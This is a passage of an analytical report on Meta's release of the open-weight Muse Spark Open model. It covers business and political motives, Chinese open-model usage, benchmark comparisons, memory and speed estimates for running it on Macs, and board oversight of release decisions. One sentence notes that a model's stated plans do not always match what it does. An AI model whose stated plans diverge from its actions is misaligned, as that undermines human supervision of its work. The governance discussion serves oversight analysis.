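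Some supporters of open models also doubted that Meta should supply them. Fight for the Future (2026), a digital rights group, agreed with Zuckerberg that people need capable open AI to defend themselves, but called the essay "ultimately self-serving". Its senior policy counsel, Matt Lane, told Chan and Ortutay that only Meta would benefit if everyone used AI systems Meta designed, even fully open ones.

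### Chinese models and American customers

Zuckerberg gave two of Meta's practical motives himself. He wrote that the United States and its allies should lead in open-source AI, which he expects to make up a large share of global use, and he asked Washington to change rules that he thinks hold American developers back. Journalists and analysts inferred the other motives in this part and the next, such as winning customers and calming investors, from Meta's situation.

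There is good evidence that Chinese open models were spreading quickly, much of it from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one interface. Park, citing a CNBC investigation, reports that Chinese models handled 4.5% of American companies' tokens there in the first half of 2025. The share was at least 30% in every week from 8 February 2026 and had peaked at 46% by the middle of the year. Bloomberg estimated it at about 60% for July, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026). The two figures may differ because they cover different weeks or count companies differently, but both show a very large rise.

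The lead lasted through the autumn. In the week ending 22 November, six Chinese models handled about 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens on OpenRouter worldwide, or 53%, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Muse Spark Open, released five weeks earlier, was not among the nine most-used models.

These figures overstate Chinese developers' market share. OpenRouter's totals leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and a token from a cheap model brings in much less money than one from an expensive model. An August commentary in Fortune (2026) put Anthropic at about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens but roughly half of its customers' spending. In November, *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026) reported a similar pattern for software development, where Claude Opus 5.5 took 22%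 of spending and the leading Chinese model 10.1%.

Data from the payments company Ramp suggest a slower shift among businesses generally. Fortune (2026) reported that among businesses on Ramp that spend money on AI, the share paying for a platform that hosts open and Chinese models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July 2026. It also found that OpenAI and Anthropic still dominated American businesses' AI purchases.

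Price explains much of the appeal of open-weight models. According to Park, DeepSeek V4 Flash costs $0.14 per million input tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 costs $5.00, about 36 times as much. A company that wants to sort customer emails or pull dates out of contracts often doesn't need the more expensive model, though it may well be better. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, compared using the best models for everyday work to "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods" in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

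Fortune noted that customers also want control, including more assurance that nobody is using their data to train a competing product. American companies that wanted that control in the summer of 2026 had few strong American models to choose from. Neil Shah of the research firm Counterpoint saw an opportunity for Meta, since most of its American rivals sell closed models.

### Investors and Meta's business

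*Meta开源最强AI模型，扎克伯格向OpenAI和Anthropic发起挑战*, the article by 鲍 that includes Shah's comment, also describes pressure from investors. Meta expected capital spending of up to $145 billion in 2026, and its shares had fallen about 10% that year as investors questioned the spending and the quality of its AI. The shares rose as much as 2.6% on the day of the pledge. 鲍 read the announcement as an attempt to show that Meta Superintelligence Labs was making progress. Nolan also thought Meta wanted to reassure investors, and perhaps to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

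This is believable, but the share price is poor evidence for it. Meta announced several things that day, and a rise of 2.6% is not unusual. Investors might also ask why Meta was giving away a product it had started selling five days earlier.

Meta may have made the pledge because it has less to lose from cheap AI than its rivals do. OpenAI and Anthropic earn their money by selling access to models, and Axios reported that widespread open models could reduce their profits just as both prepare to go public. Meta earns most of its money from advertising. If models become cheap and interchangeable, that would hurt Meta's new business of selling them but not its main business.

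Nick Patience, an analyst at the Futurum Group, proposed another motive in *Meta Reopens Its Models* (2026). He called Meta's open models a way for the company to reach hardware it does not control. This fits Muse Glimmer, which runs on ordinary computers, much better than Muse Spark Open, which is far too big for them.

Siegler was more cynical about the timing. Meta had dropped open models when closed ones seemed to have won, and returned to them after Chinese developers had shown there was demand. Siegler doubted that Meta would have said much about openness if it had been in the lead, or if OpenAI and Anthropic had still been far ahead. The order of events supports this reading, because a company committed to openness on principle would have had the same reasons to publish Muse Spark's weights in April.

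### The letter of July 2026

By the time of the pledge, there was also a political dispute in Washington over open weights. In July, Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, a free Chinese model that came close to the best American ones. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open models, partly because it feared a serious cyberattack.

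On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies replied with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Google and OpenAI signed the following weekend. The list had more than 270 signatories when Microsoft closed it.

The signatories argued that open weights lower costs, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They admitted that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them and that modified copies are hard to trace. They answered that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outside researchers can find flaws in an open model. Zuckerberg made much the same case 17 days later, following a July opinion piece on similar themes in the *Wall Street Journal*. Meta had thus already joined the ongoing campaign when it made its pledge.

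Forlini doubted that principle was the whole explanation, because nearly every company involved had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run open models. OpenAI's interest is less obvious, since it sells mostly closed models. Its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that "having more models is a good thing". Forlini suggested that OpenAI may have been worried about the government deciding which models companies can offer. In June, the administration had effectively forced two Anthropic models off the market over security concerns.

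Anthropic was the only leading AI developer that declined to sign the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). In his statement of 27 July, Amodei wrote that the company had never asked for a ban on open-weight models. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop attackers, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He agreed with the letter about access, competition and customer control, but did not accept that open models necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

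Siegler noted that many people took Anthropic's refusal as a way of protecting its business, while others thought Amodei meant what he said. Amodei's position is at least consistent with his stated worry about biology, and it is closer to Zuckerberg's than the publicity suggested. Both men oppose a ban on Chinese open models and want to keep limiting exports of advanced chips to China.

Amodei and Zuckerberg disagree more about what should happen before a release. Amodei wants the law to require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Zuckerberg prefers close cooperation with the government to a fixed review, and warned that delaying American releases "even by a month" could put the country's lead at risk. The case for Amodei's proposal is stronger for open-weight models, because a developer can't recall the weights after releasing them. Delaying those releases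 would also affect Meta's plans the most.

### Distillation and training data

The other main disagreement is about distilling a rival's stronger, closed model. Amodei argues that this has helped Chinese developers come within a few months of American ones despite having fewer chips. He wants the government to crack down on industrial-scale distillation of this kind. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied for help against large-scale distillation.

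The July letter defended distillation as a normal technique but accepted that the law should deal with "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models". Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, found this defence the only surprising part of the letter. Zuckerberg went further in August and asked policymakers to protect "the principle that you can learn from anything you can observe". He also complained that American developers face more restrictions on training data than foreign ones, and said that American open models would not lead for long unless this changed.

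Platformer pointed out how well these requests suit Meta. Legal protection for distillation would let it learn from its rivals' best models, and looser rules on data could help it against lawsuits from people whose work it trained on. Meta's clear interest in these changes does not show that it has distilled a rival's model. Meta trained Glimmer using its own model, a practice that Amodei's proposed crackdown would not affect.

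Zuckerberg's proposal also might not help the United States stay ahead. If anyone may learn from any model, Chinese developers could keep learning from American ones. Meta doesn't seem to apply the principle fully to itself, since the licence for Muse Spark Open, as Lambert reads it, attaches Meta's conditions to whatever people train on the model's outputs.

Platformer reported that Meta had also created four political action committees to fight state regulation of AI and planned to spend $65 million in 2026. Austin asked how talk of a "balance of power" was consistent with spending tens of millions of dollars against candidates who want elected leaders to regulate AI. None of this spending was specifically about Muse Spark 1.2, but Nolan suggested that open models would give Meta a political argument for public and government support. That argument is easier to make for a company that has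 published a large model than for one that has only promised to.

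## How capable Muse Spark 1.2 is and what it takes to run

The political argument for Meta's release and the release's value to developers both depend on how good the model is. In August 2026, Muse Spark 1.2 was strong but not one of the very best. Independent tests put it about level with OpenAI's older GPT-5.5. It trailed the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as a Chinese model that anyone could already download. Muse Spark Open became the best American open-weight model when it came out in October, though several Chinese ones beat it. It is so large that very few people can run it at home.

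### Meta's own comparison

In charts Meta published at the launch on 5 August, Muse Spark 1.2 came second to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on three coding tests. DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code* lists the tests. Terminal-Bench 2.1 tests a model on tasks it does by typing commands into a computer's terminal, DeepSWE v1.1 sets long software engineering tasks, and the third was an internal Meta test. Meta ran each model in a coding program made by that model's developer, so Muse Spark 1.2 ran in Muse Code, the program Meta had trained it with. Developers who use Muse Spark 1.2 in a different program may get worse results. Meta also acknowledged that its setup might not suit competitors' models, which could have scored higher with a different setup.

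Meta's choice of competitors also helped, since its August charts included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra but not the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. In a later table that did include Sol, on Meta's page for *Muse Spark 1.3*, Muse Spark 1.2 scored 55.0 on DeepSWE, far below Sol's 73.0 and Opus 5's 74.0. The gap on Terminal-Bench was smaller, at 82.9 against 88.8 for Sol and 86.7 for Opus 5. With Sol in the August charts, Muse Spark 1.2 would probably have come third on both tests. Of the later table's eleven tests, it beat Sol only on JobBench, which covers the use of professional tools.

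### Independent scores in August

Artificial Analysis combines its test results into one score, the Intelligence Index. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight in the index to work done by agents, which Meta was targeting. Its report on the August launch, *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026), gave the model 54. The table compares the model with its main rivals on the same version of the index, 4.1. The last column shows the average cost per task in the index. The costs for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.2 come from a July post by Artificial Analysis (2026).

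| Model | Weights in August | Index score (version 4.1) | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 61 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 60 | $2.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 59 | $1.04 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 57 | $0.86 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 55 | $1.18 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | Closed | 54 | $0.40 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | 54 | $0.37 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 51 | $0.32 |

Whether this made Muse Spark 1.2 one of the world's leading models depends on how many models count as leading. Meta tied for third place among American companies with SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, and the best model was only seven points ahead. But several better models were available, and customers who wanted one they could download could get Kimi K3.

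Muse Spark 1.2 did better on price. Kimi K3 cost more than twice as much per task, and GPT-5.5 about three times as much. Cost per task is a fairer measure than price per token because some models use many more tokens to do the same work. Meta had not changed its token prices since version 1.1, but version 1.2 used about 53% more input tokens and 36% more output tokens, so a task that had cost $0.29 now cost $0.40.

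Most of the improvement over version 1.1 came from GDPval-AA v2, a test of office work such as preparing presentations and analyses. It rates models on the Elo scale, which chess players also use. Muse Spark 1.2 came fifth with 1631, up 260 points from version 1.1. Opus 5 had 1852 and Kimi K3 had 1685. Under the usual Elo formula, a model rated D points above another should win this share of direct comparisons:

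1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A judge would therefore prefer Opus 5's work to Muse Spark 1.2's about 78% of the time, and Kimi K3's about 58% of the time. A customer would probably notice the difference from Opus 5, but might need many examples to see the difference from Kimi K3.

Artificial Analysis measured Muse Spark 1.2 at 80% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, close to the figure in Meta's later table, so Meta's coding results have some independent support. The model scored much lower on two other benchmarks, with 27% on τ³-Banking, a test of how well agents use software tools, and 18% on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems.

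Version 1.2 also declined to answer factual questions more often than version 1.1. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions, penalizes wrong answers but not declining to answer. Version 1.1 attempted 82% of the questions, and version 1.2 attempted 67%. Version 1.2 gave fewer wrong answers as a result, but its share of correct answers also fell, from 41% to 38%. That is a good trade-off for users who can look up the answers the model doesn't give.

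### Why 54 and 57 are both right

The day after the launch, Muse Spark 1.2's score on the Artificial Analysis index rose by 2.7 points, although the model had not changed. Artificial Analysis (2026) had switched to version 4.1.1 of the index, which used newer models as graders and corrected grading errors in the banking test. Most models' scores moved by less than a point, and no other model gained as much as Muse Spark 1.2. Opus 5 now scored 63.

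Reports from the day of the pledge therefore give Muse Spark 1.2 a score of 57, as does Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026). Kimi K3 also has a 57 in the table, but it got that score on the older version, so the matching scores do not mean the two models performed equally well.

On the newer version, Muse Spark 1.2 scored higher than most Chinese open-weight models. Willison (2026) reported on 17 August that GLM-5.2 and a new edition of DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 53 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52. Willison called the Qwen model "truly astonishing" because it has only 27 billion parameters, compared with 753 billion for GLM-5.2 and 1.7 trillion for DeepSeek V4 Pro. GLM-5.3, which Zhipu AI released the next day, later scored well above the open version of Muse Spark.

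Meta soon had a higher-scoring model, version 1.3, which the pledge did not cover. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) scored the new model's generally available setting at 61 and a setting for selected partners at 62, with version 1.2 still at 57. Version 1.3 tied with GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Muse Spark Open against its rivals in October

Meta's results for the downloadable model were mixed. According to 凤凰网's *Meta发布“美国最强”开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters, the model beat every competitor Meta listed on JobBench and on MCP-Atlas, another test of tool use. It trailed Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 on GDPval-AA, terminal coding and long software tasks, although Meta had trained Muse Spark 1.2 mainly to improve its coding.

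Meta reported a score of 76.4 for Muse Spark Open on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 6.5 points lower than its September figure for Muse Spark 1.2. The extra safety training may have reduced the model's coding ability. The difference could also come from the program Meta ran the models in, since results on this test depend on the commands and tools a model has. The open version scored only one point lower on the Artificial Analysis index, so any general loss of ability was probably small.

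By the autumn, Artificial Analysis had replaced many of the tests in its index. It says version 5.0.1 has nine tests, including new ones for office work and business software. Raschka explains that the coding part is now 60% FrontierCode and 40% Terminal-Bench, and warns that score differences between versions of the index may come from the tests as much as from the models. The autumn scores are far lower than August's because the tests changed. Muse Spark 1.2 scored 57 in August but only about 40 on the new tests, close to Muse Spark Open's 39 in October.

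Compared with models on the same list, 39 is respectable but not outstanding. 智东西's *刚刚，美国最强开源模型发布！放中国只能排第七？* (2026), whose headline asks whether the model would rank only seventh in China, gives these scores for open-weight models in mid-October:

| Model | Developer | Index score, mid-October |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | 46 |
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu AI | 45 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group | 41 |
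| Muse Spark Open | Meta | 39 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 39 |

Kimi K3 and StepFun's Step 5 Preview were also ahead of Meta's model. Lambert similarly placed Meta's model above GLM-5.2 and near DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The Chinese lead grew again on 23 October, eight days after Meta's release, when Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro. It entered the index fourth among all models, open or closed, and Artificial Analysis expected it to lead the open-weight ones.

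Lambert still thought Muse Spark Open was "good enough" to succeed, because developers adopt Western open models far more readily than Chinese ones of similar size and ability. By late November, its usage on OpenRouter did not yet reflect that advantage.

### The most capable American open-weight model

Meta made a narrower claim than it had in August, calling Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model "to date", and the evidence supports this. On the day of the release, Artificial Analysis had named Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL as the leading American open-weight model, with a score of 26. Meta's model scored 13 points higher, which reduced the best Chinese model's lead over American ones from 20 points to 7. Lambert estimated more cautiously that the gap had roughly halved, but also ranked Muse Spark Open first among American open models "by quite some margin".

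The French model Mistral Large 4 came close with a score of 38, but nobody could yet download it or Beam, an American model from Reflection. Lambert wrote that without Beam and Muse Spark Open, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. Meta therefore led a group of American models that had been far behind the Chinese ones.

Meta could have opened a newer, more capable model. According to 凤凰网, Wang told Reuters that Meta does not usually open its strongest models, for both safety and capability reasons, but intends to keep releasing good ones.

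Amazon released its own open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December. The October claim that Muse Spark Open was the best American open-weight model "to date" covers only models released by then, and Ergo may be better. Checking this would require scores for both models on the same version of the same tests. Until someone makes that comparison, it is safer to say that Muse Spark Open was the best at its release than that it still is.

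### The design and the million-token window

Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active, which makes it medium-sized compared with its strongest rivals. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than three times as many, according to Tunguz, an investor who writes about the industry. GLM-5.2 is slightly smaller than Meta's model.

PyTorch describes Muse Spark 1.2 as a model built for long tasks. Meta trained it to browse the web, operate desktop and mobile software, and divide a job among several copies of itself. Before acting, it writes a short comment about what it intends to do so that a person can follow and supervise its work, though a model's stated plans do not always match what it does.

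Its context window, the amount of material it can take into account at once, is one million tokens. That is roughly 750,000 English words, or a software project with thousands of files. Taking in that much text does not guarantee that a model will find the right part of it. Meta's September table includes MRCR, a test in which a model has to find one particular passage among several similar ones in a very long conversation. Meta reports these results:

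| Length of the conversation | Muse Spark 1.2 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Muse Spark 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 66.3 | 91.5 | 98.5 |
| 512,000 to 1 million tokens | 55.5 | 73.8 | 98.1 |

Version 1.2 makes many mistakes at these lengths, and Muse Spark Open probably does too, since Meta built it from the same model. A programmer could load an entire project into the window, but the model might miss an important line, so selecting the relevant files first would often work better. Version 1.3 shares its base model with Muse Spark Open and rarely makes these mistakes, so Meta apparently fixed the problem in later training. Outsiders could try to do the same with the open weights, but they would need a lot of computing power and suitable data.

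### Fitting the weights into memory

All 816 billion weights have to fit in memory, not just the active ones. There are 8 bits in a byte, so the size of the weights is the number of parameters times the bits per weight, divided by 8:

- 16 bits: 816 billion × 2 bytes = 1,632 GB
- 8 bits: 816 billion × 1 byte = 816 GB
- 4 bits: 816 billion × 0.5 bytes = 408 GB

Meta said that two Apple Mac Studio desktops with the M5 Ultra chip could hold the entire model. Each can have up to 512 GB of memory, for a total of 1,024 GB. That is enough for an 8-bit version, with about 200 GB to spare, and easily enough for a 4-bit version, but not for the 16-bit version Meta released.

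Apple used a 4-bit format called NVFP4 when it tested the model. According to Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026), the weights took about 493 GB in that format, 85 GB more than the simple calculation gives. Most of the difference comes from the format itself. NVFP4 stores the weights in groups of 16, and each group needs an extra 8-bit number to set its scale, which adds half a bit per weight:

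816 billion × 4.5 ÷ 8 ≈ 459 GB

The remaining 34 GB is about what one would expect if Apple had left 3% of the weights at 16 bits. Developers often do this for the parts of a model that lose the most quality when compressed.

At 493 GB, the weights alone would just fit on one 512 GB Mac, but the computer also needs memory for its own software and for intermediate results, which grow with the length of the conversation. When Apple tested a smaller model, Qwen 3.8 27B, the weights took 54 GB at 16 bits, but the model needed up to 68 GB with a context of about 65,000 tokens. Muse Spark Open would run out of memory on a single Mac, so Apple split it across two or four.

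Someone with one Mac could compress the model further, to 3 bits. The weights would then take about 306 GB, or somewhat more with the scale numbers, but the answers would probably get worse. Even the 4-bit version may perform worse than the model that scored 39, since Apple's results cover speed and power use but not the quality of the answers.

### How fast it runs

To produce each token, a computer has to read all the active weights from memory. For one user, this reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so dividing the memory speed by the size of the active weights gives an upper limit on how fast the model can write. An M5 Ultra reads 1.2 terabytes, or 1,200 GB, a second. At 8 bits, the 42 billion active weights take 42 GB:

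1,200 ÷ 42 ≈ 29 tokens a second

Apple's 4-bit version averages about 4.8 bits per weight, counting the scale numbers and any uncompressed parts. The active weights then take about 25 GB, and the limit rises to about 47 tokens a second.

Adding a second Mac does not necessarily raise this limit. Apple tested two ways of dividing the work. In pipeline parallelism, the first Mac runs the first half of the model's layers and passes the result to the second, which runs the rest. This is simple, but for a single conversation one Mac is always waiting for the other. In tensor parallelism, each Mac holds part of every layer, so they all read their weights at the same time. Four Macs could in theory reach about 190 tokens a second this way, but they must combine their results repeatedly for every token.

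KMUG's *맥 스튜디오 4대로 8,160억 매개변수 AI 모델 구동…초당 36토큰 넘어* (2026), a report on Apple's test, gives a measured speed of 36.73 tokens a second for four Macs with a context of 8,192 tokens. That is about a fifth of the theoretical limit for four machines, and less than the limit for one. The Macs must have spent most of their time on something other than reading weights, and the repeated exchanges between them are a likely cause. The calculation can still rule out impossible speeds, but it badly overestimates the speed a group of computers will achieve.

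Meta advertised two Macs, and KMUG reports that the model ran much faster on four. Doubling the number of machines should at most roughly double the speed, so a pair probably produces at least 18 tokens a second but clearly fewer than 36.

Apple notes that 36 tokens a second is well above average reading speed, and even 18 is fast enough for conversation. Agents need more speed because they may write a lot that nobody reads, such as reasoning, commands and failed attempts at a program. If a task takes 100,000 tokens, four Macs would take about 45 minutes to write them, and two Macs at 18 tokens a second would take an hour and a half. Artificial Analysis measured 194 tokens a second for Muse Spark 1.2 on Meta's service, where writing the same number would take less than nine minutes.

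Long inputs cause another delay, because the model has to process them before it writes anything. This step depends mostly on arithmetic speed. In Apple's tests on smaller models, the M5 Ultra did it up to 4.6 times as fast as its predecessor. The longest context Apple tested was 65,536 tokens, less than 7% of what Muse Spark Open can accept. Someone who fills the whole window at home would probably wait much longer.

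### Who can run it at home

Meta called Muse Spark Open the first model in its class to run on two desktop Macs, but people had already run comparable models on less hardware. MacStories' *The Potential of M6 and M5 Ultra for Local AI on macOS* describes someone who got up to 17 tokens a second from GLM-5.2 on one Mac Studio with the older M3 Ultra chip. The same person ran the much larger Kimi K3 on a single machine, but at no more than 3 tokens a second. Kimi K3's weights would take about 1,400 GB at 4 bits, more than two of the new Macs can hold. For home use, Muse Spark Open's smaller size is an advantage over Kimi K3, its strongest rival, but less of one over GLM-5.2.

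The hardware is expensive. MacStories expected a single computer for models of this kind to cost more than $20,000, so a pair would cost over $40,000. At Meta's standard price of $4.25 per million output tokens for Muse Spark 1.2, the same money would buy about 9.4 billion tokens. Even at the speed of four Macs, writing that many would take eight years of continuous work:

9.4 billion ÷ 36.73 ≈ 256 million seconds ≈ 8 years

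This calculation leaves out input tokens, which Meta also charges for and which agents use in large numbers, so the real break-even point would come sooner. It also leaves out electricity, which matters less because Apple measured peak power of about 300 watts per M5 Ultra machine, though with smaller models. Saving money is still a poor reason for one person to buy the hardware. Privacy and a wish to study or change the model are better reasons.

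A standard server with eight Nvidia H100 processors has 640 GB of memory, enough for the 4-bit version but not the 8-bit one. A server with eight of AMD's newer MI350 series processors, for which Meta has optimized the model, has about 2,300 GB and could run the full 16-bit version. Such a server costs far more than two Macs but can serve a whole office.

Everyone else who wants to use Muse Spark Open will need a hosting company. Hosts can charge little because they serve many people at once. Reading the weights is the slowest part of the work, and when several users' tokens need the same weights, the processor reads those weights only once. Someone running a single conversation on two Macs doesn't get this benefit.

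Customers should still compare hosts, which may compress the model by different amounts to save memory. In November, Artificial Analysis added Muse Spark Open to an index of how accurately hosting services run the models they offer. A developer who has tested one host's copy should test again before moving to a cheaper host.

For people who mainly want a capable model on their own computer, a smaller one makes more sense. Meta's own smaller model, Muse Glimmer, scored only 35 on the version of the index that gave Muse Spark 1.2 a 57. Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on that version and fits comfortably on one Mac. Anyone who doesn't specifically need Muse Spark 1.2 would get most of its measured ability from Qwen at a small fraction of the cost.

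## The board's power over model releases

Meta has built stronger models than Muse Spark Open, and who decides whether a release is safe matters more with each stronger model. On the day of the pledge, Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's essay that no one person, including him, should decide alone how the company deploys superintelligence. He announced that Meta would therefore give its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release met them.

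In describing the measure, Zuckerberg wrote of "each model release", which includes closed models as well as open ones, and Axios reported the directors' new power separately from the plan to publish Muse Spark 1.2's weights. The measure was therefore not a condition specific to that model, and it should also apply to Muse Spark 1.3 and to the two Wonder models, which Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes as the company's most capable. Huxiu's *扎克伯格发长文定义Meta的AI路线图* (2026), an analysis by Tencent's technology news service, says the directors review only "major" releases, but Zuckerberg's own wording is the better guide. Under the narrower rule, someone would have to decide which releases were too small to count.

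### Approving and reviewing

If the directors have to approve the safety criteria, management can't adopt criteria they reject. The power to review models is weaker, because the directors may find that a model fails the criteria and still be unable to stop its release. Zuckerberg did not say whether they could block a release, or whether they would review a model before or after it came out. If a model failed a review after its release, Meta could withdraw it if it was closed, but could not recall weights it had already released.

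Zuckerberg referred to "our independent board of directors", which leaves some doubt about who would vote. He chairs Meta's board, so the board as a whole is not independent of management. He probably meant that only the independent members would decide, but Meta would need a written rule to exclude him from the vote.

Meta has written rules on other subjects that set out who acts and when. Its *Exhibit A Corporate Governance Enhancements* (2025) covers a board committee that evaluates conflicts of interest, and bars its members from taking part when a conflict involves them. It also requires the chief legal officer, or someone that officer chooses, to approve executives' prearranged plans for selling shares before any sale. Zuckerberg described the release measure without comparable detail. He wrote that Meta "is implementing" the structure but gave no starting date.

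Even so, the measure would give the directors a more specific job than they had before. Before the pledge, Meta's *Corporate Governance Guidelines* described the board as advising managers, monitoring managers' performance and approving some significant transactions. Meta (2024) told shareholders in its annual proxy statement that the board oversaw how the company managed risks, including those from AI. Directors can do this by listening to managers' reports and asking questions, but to approve criteria they have to agree to a particular standard before they face the pressure of a launch date.

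### How Meta approved releases before the pledge

Meta already had a published procedure for approving releases, set out in the second version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* from April 2026. Staff first compare a planned model with similar ones and work out how someone could use it to cause a catastrophe. They then test the model, typically before adding safeguards. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk use the results to assign a risk level, which determines the safeguards the model needs.

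Once the safeguards are in place, staff assess the remaining risk. Research or product teams and, where necessary, specialists from other fields review that assessment. Finally, the Chief AI Officer or the Director approves the model, asks for more tests or requires more safeguards. The table compares this procedure with what Zuckerberg announced in August.

| Step | April framework | August essay |
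|---|---|---|
| Drafting the criteria | Director of Alignment and Risk, under the Chief AI Officer | No details |
| Approving the criteria | Chief AI Officer oversees the whole process | Independent directors |
| Checking a model against the criteria | The two officers and internal reviewers | Independent directors review each release |
| Approving the release | Chief AI Officer or the Director | No details |
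| If a model falls short | More tests or more safeguards | No details |

The two could be compatible if the Director's staff drafted the criteria and ran the tests, the independent directors approved the criteria and checked the results, and the Chief AI Officer still gave the final approval. This is a guess, and Meta may have changed the roles since. By October it was using a successor, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework.

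The independent directors could help correct a weakness in the April procedure. Wang, the Chief AI Officer, also runs the division that builds the models and supervises the Director of Alignment and Risk. He therefore has a strong interest in the releases he approves going ahead on time. Since either officer can approve a model, the Director may also be unable to stop a release that Wang wants.

The framework gave the board only general oversight of legal and product compliance. Meta was developing a way for employees to report breaches of the framework, anonymously if they wished, but the reports would go to an internal governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director, not to the board. If an employee warned that Wang was about to release a dangerous model, Wang would be among the recipients. Board members who have to judge releases need to receive such warnings themselves.

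The directors also need evidence, and they have no laboratory of their own. Austin wondered how many of Meta's responsible-technology and civil rights staff were left after thousands of layoffs, and recalled that in 2023 Zuckerberg had asked for more engineers relative to other roles. Austin was writing about civil rights, not catastrophic risks, but directors who rely on internal reports have the same problem if the staff who would have written critical ones have left. They could hire outside testers instead, but Zuckerberg did not say whether they would have the money or access to do so.

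The board may also have little time to review each model. Meta introduced four models in the 43 days from Muse Spark 1.3 to Muse Spark Open. Independent directors work part-time and usually have other jobs, so they could not study four models closely in that time without a committee and a good deal of help. They might end up reading management's summaries instead.

### Whether the directors reviewed Muse Spark Open

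The October release of Muse Spark 1.2's weights was a natural first test of the measure. Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open states that the model met the release thresholds in the company's framework, but does not mention the directors.

That is weak evidence that they were not involved, since companies seldom discuss board business in product announcements. Still, Meta had made both promises on the same day, and the release was an easy chance to show the new arrangement at work. The full evaluation report that Meta promised may make this clearer. Under the April framework, such reports describe the internal process behind the recommendation to release a model. If Meta kept that rule in the successor framework, any review by the directors should appear there.

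A committee charter would be better evidence that the measure is permanent, because it would name the directors responsible and set out their duties. Zuckerberg's essay does not name a committee.

Amodei called for companies and countries to coordinate a slowdown in AI development, and Altman and Elon Musk supported the idea. Zuckerberg replied in September that each lab had the responsibility and the incentive to develop its models safely, and faced "significant liability" if it did not, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He added that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to make it safe. The article does not mention Meta's directors.

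The delay counts in Meta's favour because it suggests that management will sometimes hold back a product without being forced to. The board's power matters when management wants to go ahead with a release and the directors think it should not. If each company is to police itself, as Zuckerberg argued, a lot depends on whether anyone inside the company can block a release.

### What independence amounts to

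Stock exchange rules define an independent director as someone who does not work for the company and has no relationship with it that would interfere with their judgment. The definition does not depend on who chose the director, so a director can qualify as independent and still owe the seat to Zuckerberg. Fortune (2025) described Zuckerberg as naming new board members himself, including Dana White, who runs the mixed martial arts promoter UFC. It listed John Elkann, another new member, as an independent director.

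Zuckerberg can also take the seat away. Meta has two main classes of shares. Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry one vote each, and class B shares carry ten. Zuckerberg owns nearly all of the roughly 340 million class B shares, and there are about 2.2 billion class A shares:

340 million × 10 = 3.4 billion votes

3.4 ÷ (3.4 + 2.2) ≈ 61%

Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the shareholder votes while owning only about 13% of Meta. Shareholders elect the directors every year, so he can replace any who oppose him. The directors choose the chief executive and could in theory dismiss him, but he could then elect new directors who would bring him back.

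A firmer rule would not solve this problem. The board can change its own governance guidelines at any time. Amending the company's charter takes a shareholder vote. That requirement protects charter rules at most companies, but Zuckerberg controls the vote at Meta.

In the essay, Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta is "a founder-controlled company", but said that the chief executives of all frontier labs have extensive authority over releases. He encouraged other companies to adopt similar structures. He is right that the problem is not unique to Meta, but he can dismiss Meta's board, which makes him less accountable to it than a chief executive whom the board can dismiss.

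Zuckerberg could win a dispute with his directors, but he probably could not keep it quiet. The directors would therefore still have some influence, because a public quarrel would hurt Meta. A company listed in the United States normally has four business days to disclose that a director has left. If the director resigned over a disagreement about how the company operates, the company has to describe the disagreement. A resignation over the safety of a model would alarm customers and draw regulators' attention.

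### A model that misses one criterion

Suppose the directors have approved a rule that a model may help with no more than 2% of the requests in a test of serious cyberattacks. A new model helps with 3%, but Meta's management does not want to wait because a rival is about to launch a competing product. A conflict like this is easy to imagine, though the numbers here are invented.

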